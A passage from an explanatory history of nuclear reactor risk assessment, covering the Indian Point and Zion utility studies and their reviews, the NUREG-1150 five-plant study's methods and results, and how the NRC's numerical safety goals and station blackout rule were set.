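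| Early deaths at Indian Point | Number | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Worst weather sampled | 57,000 | About once in a billion reactor-years |
| Level reached in 1 of every 100 SST1 releases | 8,300 | Once in 10 million reactor-years |
| Average after an SST1 release | 830 | One release in 100,000 reactor-years |
| Average weighted by frequency | 0.0083 | Every reactor-year |

The last figure equals an average of one early death per 120 reactor-years. Cancer would add more deaths, since an SST1 release would cause about 7,800 cancer deaths on average, or 0.078 per reactor-year. The peak contributes less than 1 percent of the frequency-weighted early deaths, so Sandia was right that it hardly affects the total risk.

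Still, the published peaks were real results. The figures for Indian Point 2 and 3 are close to the 57,000 deaths scaled down to the size of those reactors. The final report, published in December, also mentions the 57,000 in a passage on evacuation. The government had not always considered a one-in-a-billion accident too rare to publish. WASH-1400 listed one in its tables in 1975, with 3,300 early deaths. That number was an average over many sites and assumed evacuation out to 25 miles. Someone who knew only that figure would not have guessed that the result for one populous site could be more than ten times higher.

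Bernero's foreword to the siting study said its results did not differ significantly from those "available in the open literature for decades". This was fair if he meant the AEC's old update of WASH-740, which estimated 45,000 deaths, but not if he meant WASH-1400.

The one-in-a-billion figure was also uncertain because it assumed one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The precursor study of the same year had estimated one case of severe core damage per 220 to 590 reactor-years during the 1970s. At those rates, the peak would still be extremely rare, occurring once in roughly 20 to 60 million reactor-years, and plants had improved since Three Mile Island. But the frequency-weighted averages would rise by a factor of 17 to 45, and early deaths at Indian Point would average one every three to seven reactor-years.

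The newspapers were wrong to present the peaks without their probabilities. Sandia and the NRC had prepared no plain account of the worst cases, although they knew that Congress had the output. The figure of 8,300 deaths at Indian Point would have informed readers better than either the peak or the average, because one large release in a hundred would cause at least that many deaths and the figure was much less affected by the flaws in the weather sampling.

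## The utilities' own studies of Zion and Indian Point

Sandia's siting study put the same hypothetical reactor at every site, so it could not show whether the real reactors near large cities were safer than average. The owners of two such sites had already paid for studies of their actual plants. Commonwealth Edison's study of Zion, 40 miles north of Chicago, came out in September 1981, and a study of Indian Point followed in March 1982. The Indian Point analysts found that the core was considerably more likely to melt than WASH-1400 had suggested, but that a melt would very rarely kill anyone quickly.

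### The petition and the expensive proposals

In September 1979, six months after Three Mile Island, the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC to shut down Indian Point Units 2 and 3 and to revoke the license of Unit 1, which had not run since 1974. Consolidated Edison owned Units 1 and 2, and the Power Authority of the State of New York owned Unit 3. The petitioners questioned whether people near the site could evacuate and complained that Unit 2 lacked safety features that Unit 3 had.

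Bickwit, the NRC's general counsel, noted in *Redraft of Indian Point Order* (1980) that more people lived within 10, 30 and 50 miles of Indian Point than of any other US nuclear plant. The population within 50 miles was more than double that of any other site. The NRC's staff estimated that Indian Point and Zion together accounted for about 40 percent of the accident risk from all US nuclear power.

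In February 1980, Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, refused to shut down Indian Point Units 2 and 3 but ordered interim measures such as more training, larger shifts and special tests. He planned similar orders for Zion. An NRC task force was considering new equipment for both sites. A filtered vent would let steam out of the containment through a filter before the pressure burst the building. A core retention device, or core catcher, would hold fuel that had melted through the reactor vessel. Denton expected such design changes to take one to two years to install.

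A second task force reported in June that Indian Point posed about the same overall risk as a typical reactor at a typical site. The site was much riskier than average, but the task force thought the plant's design made up for this, though it was much less sure about the design than about the site. The Commission let the reactors keep running but ordered a hearing on their long-term safety, despite the owners' efforts to dissuade it.

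### What the owners' analysts did differently

The Power Authority of the State of New York and Con Edison hired three contractors for the *Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study*, which involved more than 50 experts, took about two years and ran to some 6,000 pages. The main contractor was Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, which also did the Zion study and was the firm of John Garrick, who helped frame PRA's three questions. The others were Westinghouse, which had supplied the reactors, and Fauske and Associates. The most accessible account is *Response To Specific Questions On The Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983) by GAO, Congress's audit agency, which drew on interviews and other experts' reviews.

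WASH-1400 had relied largely on failure rates borrowed from other industries. The new studies used Bayes' theorem to combine general data and expert opinion with each plant's own records. Suppose, for example, that general data suggest a type of pump fails in 1 percent of starts, and the analysts give this as much weight as 2 failures in 200 starts. If the plant's own pump has failed 6 times in 300 starts, the combined estimate is 8 failures in 500, or 1.6 percent. If the pump has started 20 times without failing, the combined estimate is 2 in 220, or 0.9 percent, whereas the plant's records alone would give an estimate of zero.

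When there are no events to learn from, an estimated frequency depends on what the analysts believed at the start. The Zion study estimated that a plant would lose all of its component cooling water, which cools important pumps, about once in 1,060 reactor-years, although this had never happened at any plant in the study's records. It gave exactly the same frequency for a large pipe break, a medium pipe break, the loss of another cooling system and two kinds of steam pipe break. Presumably the analysts started with the same general belief about each of these faults and had no events to revise it with.

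The studies also covered earthquakes, fires, floods, high winds and aircraft crashes in more detail than earlier ones had. For earthquakes, the analysts estimated how often the ground would shake at a given strength and how likely each important structure was to fail at that strength. The Zion study concluded that earthquakes would melt the core about once in 180,000 reactor-years, whereas WASH-1400 had estimated once in ten million. In the study's main earthquake sequence, the shaking cut off grid power and disabled the pumps that cooled the diesel generators, causing a station blackout.

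At Indian Point 2, the earthquake estimate was about once in 7,000 reactor-years, roughly 1,400 times the frequency in WASH-1400. Unit 2's control room was more likely to fail in an earthquake than Unit 3's, and the soil piled against one side of the containment building made it more vulnerable too. The study estimated that fires would melt the core about once in 4,900 reactor-years, twenty times as often as WASH-1400 had estimated after the Browns Ferry fire.

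The containment analysis was also more detailed. The Indian Point team sorted core-melt accidents into 21 groups according to how the core melted and whether the containment's fans and sprays still worked. It then traced these groups through 12 event trees with more than 12,000 end points and sorted the end points into 13 kinds of release. Three kinds were severe enough to cause early deaths. These were about 1,000 times less likely than the milder releases because they required the containment to fail early or be open to the outside from the start.

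### Frequent melts and rare early deaths

The owners' results and the reviewers' revisions differed by a factor of two to seven. The Zion figures are sums of the frequencies of different kinds of melt and exclude fires.

| Reactor | Owners' average estimate of core melt | Leading causes, according to the owners | Reviewers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point 2 | 1 in 2,100 reactor-years | Fires 43 percent, earthquakes 30 percent, loss of coolant 10 percent, wind 9 percent | 1 in 1,000 |
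| Indian Point 3 | 1 in 5,300 | Loss of coolant 61 percent, fires 33 percent | 1 in 1,500 |
| Zion | about 1 in 19,000 | Small loss of coolant followed by failure to recirculate water, about 30 percent | about 1 in 2,700 |

WASH-1400 mostly reported medians, so the fairest comparison is with the medians for Indian Point. The median for Unit 2 was 1 in 2,500, about eight times WASH-1400's 1 in 20,000, and the median for Unit 3 was 1 in 11,000, about twice WASH-1400's figure.

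The owners' best estimate was that an accident causing any early deaths would occur at Unit 2 once in 17 million reactor-years, and one causing 1,000 or more once in a billion. Sandia's siting study had assumed that a release causing an average of 830 early deaths at Indian Point would occur once in 100,000 reactor-years. Most of this difference comes from how often the analysts expected the containment to fail early.

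The cancer estimates were much less comforting. The best estimate for Unit 2 was that an accident eventually causing 1,000 or more cancer deaths would occur once in 10,000 reactor-years, which means roughly one core melt in four would be that severe. A late containment failure leaves time to evacuate but can still expose a large population.

### What Sandia found

The NRC hired Sandia National Laboratories to check the accident sequences in both studies. Its *Review and Evaluation of the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* circulated as a draft in August 1982, and the final version followed in December as NUREG/CR-2934. According to GAO, Sandia found that the owners had omitted a pipe break in the component cooling water system, an event Sandia considered the leading cause of core melt at Unit 3.

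The owners had added a category called "other" to allow for accidents nobody had imagined. They gave it a low probability, reasoning that they would have known about anything frequent, but the pipe break they had missed was more likely than the probability they assigned to the category.

Sandia also thought hurricanes would melt the core at Unit 2 about 20 times as often as the owners had estimated. It raised their estimates for accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down as well. The owners had identified five design problems during the study and calculated the risk as if they had already fixed them, but then postponed one of the repairs. Without that repair, this kind of accident was about 17 times as likely to melt the core at Unit 2 as the owners had calculated, and 23 times as likely at Unit 3.

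The NRC's estimate for Unit 3 was outside the owners' 90 percent limit of one in 1,800, but its staff considered the differences unimportant because they thought the owners had made their uncertainty ranges too narrow. The NRC did not calculate a range of its own, reasoning that nobody could derive one mathematically for faults missing from the analysis.

At Zion, the most important correction also involved component cooling water. Berry, Brisbin and colleagues, in *Review and Evaluation of the Zion Probabilistic Safety Study*, published in 1984 as NUREG/CR-3300, describe what would happen if the system failed:

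1. The seals on the four main coolant pumps lose one source of cooling. The charging pumps provide another, but they also need component cooling water, and both fail within about ten minutes.
2. About half an hour later, the seals begin to leak up to 1,200 gallons a minute from the reactor.
3. The emergency injection pumps start, but they fail in about five minutes because they depend on the same cooling water.
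4. The core melts unless someone restores cooling to the injection pumps within about 45 minutes.

One failure both causes the leak and disables the pumps that should replace the lost water. The owners' team had believed these pumps could run without component cooling water, but Commonwealth Edison later told the NRC that they could not. Sandia estimated this accident would happen about once in 5,000 reactor-years. Together with similar accidents that began with a loss of grid power, it made up more than 80 percent of the revised total.

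That total depended heavily on the seals. If they did not leak, the core melt frequency at Zion would fall by about a factor of ten. The two sides also disagreed about how many cooling pumps the plant needed, but Sandia found that the owners' assumptions gave about the same answer.

Sandia could not correct the Zion fire analysis, which had calculated the risk for only two areas of the plant and had not properly examined the component cooling pump room. As a rough upper limit, fires might raise the frequency of one serious type of core melt, in which the containment also lost its cooling, by a factor of seven. Sandia recommended a new analysis.

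### The owners' incentives

The owners chose the analysts and had the most to lose from an alarming result. GAO warned that without standard methods, analysts could choose methods that gave a desired answer. Some choices in the Zion study favored the owners. The team generally widened the uncertainty ranges it took from WASH-1400, which raises the average of a lognormal distribution. It did not do so for pipe breaks or reactor vessel ruptures, and Berry and colleagues found that widening those ranges too would have given substantially higher estimates for both.

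All three totals rose when the government's reviewers checked them. The increases are only limited evidence that the owners had been optimistic, because the reviewers were mainly looking for omissions, and correcting an omission usually raises the estimate. The reviewers also found cases in which the owners had been too pessimistic. For example, the Zion study had assumed that the plant's main feedwater pumps would be unavailable after every accident.

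The utilities' study of Indian Point reported that the core at Unit 2 might melt once in 2,100 reactor-years, mainly because of fires and earthquakes, which the government's own study had ranked much lower. Given that result, the utilities' study was probably not meant only to reassure the public. The finding may also have suited the owners, since strengthening a few weak points would probably cost less than installing a filtered vent.

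The government could check much, but not all, of the work. Sandia assumed that the owners had described their plants correctly. One of its analysts found some estimates of human error "difficult to impossible" to evaluate because the study explained them so poorly. CRACIT, the code that calculated deaths at Indian Point, belonged to Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, and outside reviewers could not examine it fully. The NRC's staff and Brookhaven therefore used their own models for the containment and the consequences. The staff also concluded that the owners had probably underestimated the harm to health by ignoring how an earthquake or hurricane bad enough to wreck the plant would hinder evacuation.

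Opponents of the plant told GAO that they could not afford a complete PRA of their own and would have to look for particular flaws. Even a reviewer with limited time could learn something from a study this large. Derby identified the three initiating events that dominated the Zion estimate and reconstructed the calculation in simplified form in *A Methodology for Reviewing Probabilistic Risk Assessments*.

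### Small repairs and the 1985 decision

The most useful results were often inexpensive to act on. While reviewing the Zion study, Sandia found that the plant's procedures did not include a test of pump room cooling. Zion's staff agreed to add one. Sandia calculated that without this test, core melt could conceivably be 50 times more frequent, though only if operators did very little to recover. Zion also began to leave certain valves open during normal operation. Their failure to open had accounted for much of the chance that one emergency cooling method would fail.

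The licensing board in the Indian Point case made its recommendations in October 1983. According to comments Con Edison filed with the NRC, the board unanimously found that the reactors posed no undue risk to the public. It thought Denton's interim measures had brought a small benefit that nobody could quantify.

The Commission issued its decision in May 1985 and left both reactors running. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1985), a memorandum from the Commission's secretary, lists the work that followed. The staff had to study whether high winds could damage Unit 2's control building and diesel generator building, or knock debris from nearby structures into them or into a water tank. The Union of Concerned Scientists had named the diesel generator building in its 1979 petition. The staff also had to report within 60 days on whether the deficiencies in emergency planning had been corrected. On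 filtered vents, the staff only had to keep up with the research.

The Commission also told the staff to cancel any of Denton's measures that other rules did not require, because the measures did not reduce the risk substantially. When the NRC did this for Unit 2 in July, it dropped 13 items and replaced eight with requirements that also applied to other reactors. The remaining 18 were already complete and could not be undone.

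## NUREG-1150, the five-plant study of 1990

In December 1990 the NRC published *Severe Accident Risks*, usually called NUREG-1150, which estimated the risks at five plants: Surry and Peach Bottom, the two in WASH-1400; Zion, whose owner had already paid for a study; Sequoyah in Tennessee; and Grand Gulf in Mississippi. The report updated WASH-1400 and gave a range of uncertainty with each main result, since reviewers had faulted the 1975 study mainly for its error bands. It did not extrapolate to other reactors, because the results depended too much on details of design and operation. According to NRC (2022), the agency sponsored no other Level 3 study for more than thirty years, until the one at Vogtle.

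Sandia did most of the work. The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory estimated core damage frequency at Zion by taking the owner's 1981 study, as corrected by the NRC's reviewers, and updating it to early 1988. Brookhaven did the rest of the Zion analysis. Battelle calculated radioactive releases.

### The chain of calculations

The analysts began with event trees and fault trees, as in WASH-1400, but they changed how they estimated common-cause failures. Instead of the geometric mean that the Lewis Committee had criticized, they used a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that also disable its identical backup. (This share was 10 percent in the earlier hypothetical example of two diesel generators.) They also worked out factors for failures of three or more components at once.

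The analysts then sorted the accident sequences into plant damage states, by which safety systems still worked and by conditions such as the pressure in the reactor. Each state was the starting point for a second, much larger event tree, which traced what could happen as the core melted. Its branches covered, for example, whether hot gas would burst a pipe and relieve the pressure, how much hydrogen would form, and whether the containment would hold. The analysts grouped the many outcomes mainly by when the containment failed.

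Detailed computer codes were too slow to calculate a release for every outcome, and no single code covered all the important physics. The team therefore wrote a short program for each plant that multiplied a few fractions. Suppose 80 percent of the iodine leaves the fuel, 30 percent of that escapes from the reactor's pipes, and 10 percent of that gets out of the containment. The release is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.4 percent of the core's iodine. The real programs did this for nine groups of elements and several release paths, with fractions based on experiments, the detailed codes and expert opinion.

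Finally, the analysts sorted the releases into 30 to 60 groups per plant and used MACCS to calculate the harm from each group in about 160 kinds of weather. In the main calculation, they assumed that 99.5 percent of the people within ten miles would evacuate.

### How the ranges were calculated

NUREG-1150 gave the most important uncertain inputs probability distributions instead of single values, as WASH-1400 had done with failure rates. The analysts then used Latin hypercube sampling to choose the input values for each run. For a set of 100 runs, the computer divides each input's distribution into 100 slices of equal probability and draws one value from every slice. It then shuffles the values, so a run might combine a high value for one input with a low value for another. Each run goes through the chain of calculations, and the spread of the 100 results is the uncertainty range.

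Unlike ordinary random sampling, this method always includes the extremes of each input. With 100 random draws, the chance of missing the top slice of a given input is 37 percent. Even so, the NRC warned that a different sample could change an average by about a factor of two.

NUREG-1150 sampled uncertain inputs only for the stages of an accident up to the release of radioactive material. There was no time in the schedule to vary the inputs to MACCS, the code that calculated the consequences of a release, apart from the weather. The ranges for deaths therefore leave out uncertainty about how material settles from the plume and how many cancers a given dose causes.

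### The 1987 draft and its critics

The NRC issued a first draft in February 1987 and received 55 sets of comments, about 800 pages in all. Two panels sponsored by the agency and one from the American Nuclear Society also reviewed it. Much of the criticism concerned the experts whose opinions had supplied many of the probabilities. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, report that critics saw a need for principles for collecting and using such opinions. The principles they describe include choosing experts with diverse views, training them to avoid known biases, and documenting their reasoning fully.

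The project then questioned experts again, using new procedures, and revised much of the technical analysis. The second draft, of June 1989, differed so much from the first that the American Nuclear Society's committee called the first obsolete. The NRC agreed and advised people to stop using the first draft's results.

A new committee led by Herbert Kouts, a former member of the Lewis Committee, spent about a year reviewing the second draft. Kouts had led one of the panels that reviewed the first draft. NRC records show that the new committee also included William Kastenberg and Leo LeSage, who had led two other reviews of that draft, LeSage's for the American Nuclear Society. All three were well placed to judge whether the project had answered their complaints, but they had already formed opinions of it. Norman Rasmussen, whose own study NUREG-1150 was updating, was also a member.

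All the reviewers wanted the NRC to publish the report without extensive reanalysis. But the Kouts committee advised caution about any core damage frequency below 10<sup>-5</sup> per reactor-year and any risk at or below 10<sup>-7</sup>, because accidents the study had left out might matter more at such low levels. The omissions included sabotage, accidents during shutdown, the effects of aging equipment, and harmful actions by operators, like those at Three Mile Island.

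### Questioning the experts

In the second round, seven panels of three to ten experts considered 28 questions. The project chose questions that seemed important to the risk, were highly uncertain and had no widely accepted data. It chose people with recognized expertise, such as publications in refereed journals, and mixed industry, universities, the NRC and its contractors on the panels. The procedure then had several steps:

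1. Specialists in decision analysis taught the experts how to express a belief as a probability distribution, and warned them that people are usually too confident. The experts practiced on almanac questions with known answers.
2. The staff presented the questions and the evidence, and suggested ways to split each question into simpler parts. Outside researchers and plant representatives could argue their views, sometimes for days. The panels could add or drop questions.
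3. The experts had one to four months to study the questions, and some ran their own calculations.
4. Each panel met again to discuss its members' methods. Nobody revealed their actual probabilities, so that no one would feel pressure to conform.
5. Two staff members, one trained in the technique and one familiar with the subject, then usually questioned each expert alone.
6. The staff turned the answers into distributions and gave every expert on a question equal weight. Each expert checked the record of his or her own views.

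The panels were varied but not fully independent of the project. Joseph Murphy, one of its three managers at the NRC, sat on a panel about accident frequencies, and several Sandia employees who contributed to the analysis sat on others. The documentation is a better safeguard because the published volumes give the individual experts' reasoning as well as the combined results. Readers can therefore see the basis for a distribution, which was often impossible with WASH-1400.

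The NRC defended giving the experts equal weight by saying that many studies had found this simple method worked best. Chhibber, Apostolakis and Okrent (1994), in *On the Use of Expert Judgments to Estimate the Pressure Increment*, object that simple methods of combining opinions often neglect the experts' biases and their dependence on one another. If several experts relied on the same computer code, for instance, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because an error in the code would affect all of them. The paper's case study is the jump in pressure inside Sequoyah's containment when molten fuel breaks through the reactor vessel.

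### How a disagreement became a distribution

Specialists disagreed about whether molten fuel would melt through the steel wall of Peach Bottom's Mark I containment. In this design, a small steel-walled chamber surrounds the reactor, and pipes lead from it to a large pool. Fuel that fell to the chamber's floor might spread out, touch the wall and melt a hole in it. Later releases would then escape without passing through the pool. The answer depended on how much fuel came out, how hot and runny it was, and how quickly it cooled.

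The panel had six members, from Sandia, Brookhaven, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Wisconsin, EPRI, and an engineering company. In an invented example, three of them think the wall would fail in about 95 percent of such accidents, and the other three in about 5 percent. Equal weighting gives a distribution with two humps and an average of 50 percent, which none of the six believes. About half the computer runs would then assume that the wall nearly always fails, and the rest that it hardly ever does. The resulting range of risk reflects the disagreement, but quoting only the average hides it.

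NUREG-1150 put the average chance that Peach Bottom's containment would fail early in a core-damage accident at 56 percent, mainly because molten fuel could attack the containment wall. More sampling could not have settled whether the wall would fail this way, because that was a question of physics that required experiments.

A second dispute was about whether a reactor vessel that broke at high pressure could spray molten fuel into the containment and heat the air enough to burst the building. This turned out to matter less than people had feared. The NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of NUREG-1150 that interprets the results, puts the chance of containment failure at Surry at about 30 percent in an extreme case with a large hole, a lot of ejected fuel and no sprays. In likelier cases the chance was a few percent or less. The analysts also thought that a hot pipe, a pump seal or a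 stuck valve would probably relieve the pressure before the vessel broke. The average chance of early failure at Surry was therefore about 1 percent.

### Results for the five plants

These estimates exclude earthquakes and fires. Surry, Zion and Sequoyah have pressurized-water reactors, and Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf have boiling-water reactors.

| Plant | Average core damage frequency, per reactor-year | 5th to 95th percentile | Average chance of early containment failure after core damage |
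|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 4.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 6.8 × 10<sup>-6</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | about 1 percent |
| Zion | 3.4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> to 8.4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | about 1 percent |
| Sequoyah | 5.7 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to 1.8 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 12 percent |
| Peach Bottom | 4.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 56 percent |
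| Grand Gulf | 4.0 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>-7</sup> to 1.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 50 percent |

Zion's average was close to Sandia's 1984 estimate of 1 in 2,700, and the main cause was again a loss of component cooling water. After the owner changed its procedures, the NRC recalculated the average at about 6 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, or 1 in 17,000.

The two boiling-water reactors did well partly because they have more ways to pump water into the core. Details specific to each plant mattered at least as much. Peach Bottom's diesel generators had failed about a tenth as often as those at an average plant, which the analysts credited to good maintenance. Grand Gulf's third diesel differs in design from the other two, and the analysts assumed that no common cause would disable all three. That assumption is reasonable for a manufacturing defect but less so for a problem such as bad fuel. Both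 plants' averages are also below the level at which the Kouts committee advised caution.

Their weaker containments offset most of this advantage. At Peach Bottom, core damage had an estimated frequency of 4.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per reactor-year and a 56 percent chance of leading to early containment failure, which gives one such failure in about 400,000 reactor-years. At Surry, early containment failure was expected about once in 2.5 million reactor-years. But accidents at Surry could also bypass the containment, through failed check valves or a broken steam generator tube, and these had an average estimated frequency of about once in 300,000 reactor-years. According to *The NUREG-1150 probabilistic risk assessment for the Surry Nuclear Power Station*, such accidents dominated the plant's risk from internal causes.

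An early containment failure does not necessarily mean a large release, because the pool at a boiling-water reactor can still trap material. This helps explain why the average risk of early death was so much lower at Peach Bottom:

| Average risk to one person, per reactor-year | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Early death, for people within a mile of the site | 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>-11</sup> |
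| Latent cancer death, for people within ten miles | 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>-10</sup> |

All four figures are far below the NRC's safety goals and also below the committee's threshold of 10<sup>-7</sup>. Peach Bottom's early-death figure is 2,000 times smaller than that threshold. When estimated risks are this low, an omitted accident could easily be the main risk, even if it would be too rare to notice in any other context.

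### Earthquakes and fires

Only Surry and Peach Bottom had full analyses of external events. Earthquakes and fires mattered there about as much as everything else combined, or more:

| Core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Surry, median | Surry, average | Peach Bottom, median | Peach Bottom, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal causes | 2.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 4.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
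| Earthquakes, Livermore curves | 1.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 4.4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 7.7 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Earthquakes, EPRI curves | 6.1 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 7.1 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Fires | 8.3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |

The two earthquake rows use the same model of each plant and differ only in the hazard curve, which gives the yearly chance that the ground will shake harder than a given amount. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI had each asked panels of experts to draw such curves for every nuclear site east of the Rocky Mountains, where damaging earthquakes are rare and data are scarce. Livermore allowed for wide uncertainty in how shaking weakens with distance but divided the region into fairly coarse zones, while EPRI used finer zones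 and allowed for very little of that uncertainty. The NRC considered both results equally valid, so it printed both, although their averages differed by a factor of about 5 at Surry and 25 at Peach Bottom.

The medians are closer together than the averages, because the Livermore averages come largely from a small chance that big earthquakes are much more common than most of the experts thought. At Surry, the average is eight times the median, and the 95th percentile is more than 1,000 times the 5th. The NRC therefore advised readers to look at the whole distribution. This is good advice, but a whole distribution is hard to use when deciding whether to strengthen a building.

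The study's list of weak points was more useful than its totals. At Surry, the welds anchoring certain electrical equipment were strong enough for the earthquake the plant was designed to survive, but might fail in one four times as strong. Cables for two redundant safety systems ran about eight inches apart in places, one above the other, so a single fire could destroy both. This problem was similar to the one at Browns Ferry and remained after the NRC had tightened its fire rules. At Peach Bottom, all four diesel generators needed cooling from one water system, which an earthquake could disable.

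The main report does not estimate deaths from reactor accidents caused by earthquakes. The NRC explained that an earthquake strong enough to wreck a reactor would also destroy houses and perhaps dams, and that there was no agreed way to estimate those losses for comparison. Sandia's supporting volumes include such calculations as tests of different assumptions. The published death totals therefore leave out what may have been the largest cause of core damage at both plants.

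### Comparison with WASH-1400

For internal causes, Surry's median fell by half, from 4.6 × 10<sup>-5</sup> in WASH-1400 to 2.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. Peach Bottom's fell by a factor of about 15, from about 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to 1.9 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. Station blackout became the leading danger at both plants, ahead of loss of coolant at Surry and of failures to shut down or remove decay heat at Peach Bottom.

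The plants had changed as well as the methods. Surry's owner had connected the emergency water systems of its two reactors so that each could help the other. The NRC estimated that this had cut the core damage frequency to about a third of its previous value. Without these connections, the new median would have been roughly 7 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, somewhat above WASH-1400's figure, so the new methods alone had not lowered the estimate. The analysts had found new dangers, such as leaking pump seals, which helped raise the estimated frequency of small losses of coolant tenfold, but they had also given operators credit for repairs that WASH-1400 ignored.

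Rasmussen and the NRC both pointed out that the ranges of the two studies overlap. This is a fair defense of the Surry estimate. With WASH-1400's error factor of 5, the old range runs from about 9 × 10<sup>-6</sup> to 2.3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> and covers most of the new one. At Peach Bottom, the same factor gives a range that starts at 6 × 10<sup>-6</sup> and overlaps only the top of the new range. The old median there is more than twice the new 95th percentile. A wider error factor, which the Lewis Committee thought WASH-1400 needed, would increase the overlap, but wide enough ranges overlap even when the estimates differ greatly.

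The earthquake estimates in WASH-1400 and NUREG-1150 also do not overlap. WASH-1400 estimated that earthquakes would cause one core melt in ten million reactor-years. NUREG-1150's medians for Surry were 60 to 150 times that rate, depending on the seismic hazard curve used.

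## How the estimates entered regulation

The safety goals that Surry and Peach Bottom met easily in NUREG-1150 date from August 1986. Until then the NRC had no official figure for acceptable risk. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts, asked for numerical goals seven weeks after the Three Mile Island accident and proposed a trial set in 1980, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The goals never became binding, but the NRC now uses limits tied to them to help decide which new requirements to impose and which old ones a plant owner may relax.

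### One-tenth of one percent

The Commission first stated its goals in words. A plant's neighbors should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. It then added two quantitative health objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed one-tenth of one percent of the risk of death from other accidents.
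- For people within ten miles, the risk of cancer death from the plant should not exceed one-tenth of one percent of the risk of cancer death from all other causes.

White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, sets out the arithmetic and compares the NRC's inputs with recent death rates:

| Yearly risk to one person | Early death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk the NRC uses | 5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-3</sup> |
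| One-tenth of one percent of it | 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> (1 in 2 million) | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> (1 in 500,000) |
| The same calculation with 2022 death rates | 6.8 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |

The accident figure comes from the 1970s, when car crashes caused about half of accidental deaths. The accidental death rate has risen since 2016, mainly because of drug overdoses. Taken literally, the objective would therefore let reactors become more dangerous, but the NRC has kept its old round numbers.

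The Commission set the ratio at one-tenth of one percent by judgment rather than calculation. It considered this low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry.

### From health objectives to working limits

Checking a plant against the health objectives takes a Level 3 study, which few plants had. NRC staff wanted limits they could check with a Level 1 or Level 2 study.

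One of these limits concerns large early releases, which escape the containment before people nearby can evacuate. In NUREG-1150's analysis of Surry, the worst release of this kind gave an average person within a mile about a 3 percent chance of early death. Dividing the objective by that chance gives 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> / 0.03, or 1.7 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per reactor-year, which the staff rounded down to 10<sup>-5</sup>. White considers this limit very cautious because it treats every early release as the worst case. But it also applies Surry's results to every American reactor, including those whose neighbors might take longer to leave.

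The ACRS proposed the limit of 10<sup>-4</sup> for core damage in 1980, before any such derivation. It doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with confidence, given earthquakes and sabotage, so it also proposed a limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, chose the same number for core damage in 1981 so that accidents like Three Mile Island would be decades apart. The Commission left the limit out of the 1986 policy but endorsed it in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

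This limit is much stricter than the health objectives. NUREG-1150's averages for Surry imply that a core-damage accident would give someone within a mile about a 1 in 2,000 chance of early death. At that rate, Surry could have a core-damage accident once every 1,000 years and still meet the early-death objective. It could have one every 25 years and still meet the cancer objective. A hundred reactors that barely met both objectives would together have a core-damage accident about every ten years.

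The Commission had also suggested that a "large release" should occur less than once in a million reactor-years, but it had not defined the term. The staff tried to define it but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

### Contaminated land and total deaths

Both objectives concern the risk to one person, so they do not depend on how many people live nearby. The ACRS's 1980 proposal had also limited total deaths and given extra weight to catastrophes. It raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000. The Commission adopted neither idea. It also reduced the radius for the cancer objective from 50 miles in earlier versions to 10, although Sandia's siting study had found that low doses could cause cancers over hundreds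 of miles.

The NRC has no goal for contaminated land either. In 1997 its staff pointed out that Chernobyl had shown how great this harm could be, but in 2000 they advised against a goal because their models of distant contamination were too weak. After Fukushima, most of the ACRS wanted the NRC to explore changes to its framework, but in 2013 the Commission chose only to update its cost-benefit guidance. The NRC therefore counts contaminated land as an expense in some decisions, but it has never said how often an accident may make a region uninhabitable.

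### Station blackout and the plant examinations

The station blackout rule of 1988 is the best example of a regulation addressing a neglected hazard that a risk study had exposed. Design-basis analysis considered only one failure beyond the initiating event, so it did not require a plant to survive losing the grid and all its emergency generators together. WASH-1400 had identified this combined loss as one of the most important potential accidents at Surry.

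The station blackout rule requires each plant to keep its core cool and its containment intact through a blackout of a specified length. The length depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the grid fails there and how long it takes to restore power. WASH-1400 multiplied largely the same quantities to estimate the frequency of a blackout accident. The NRC's guidance used them to set periods of 2 to 16 hours. All of these periods were based on the assumption that power would return within a day, which it did not at Fukushima.

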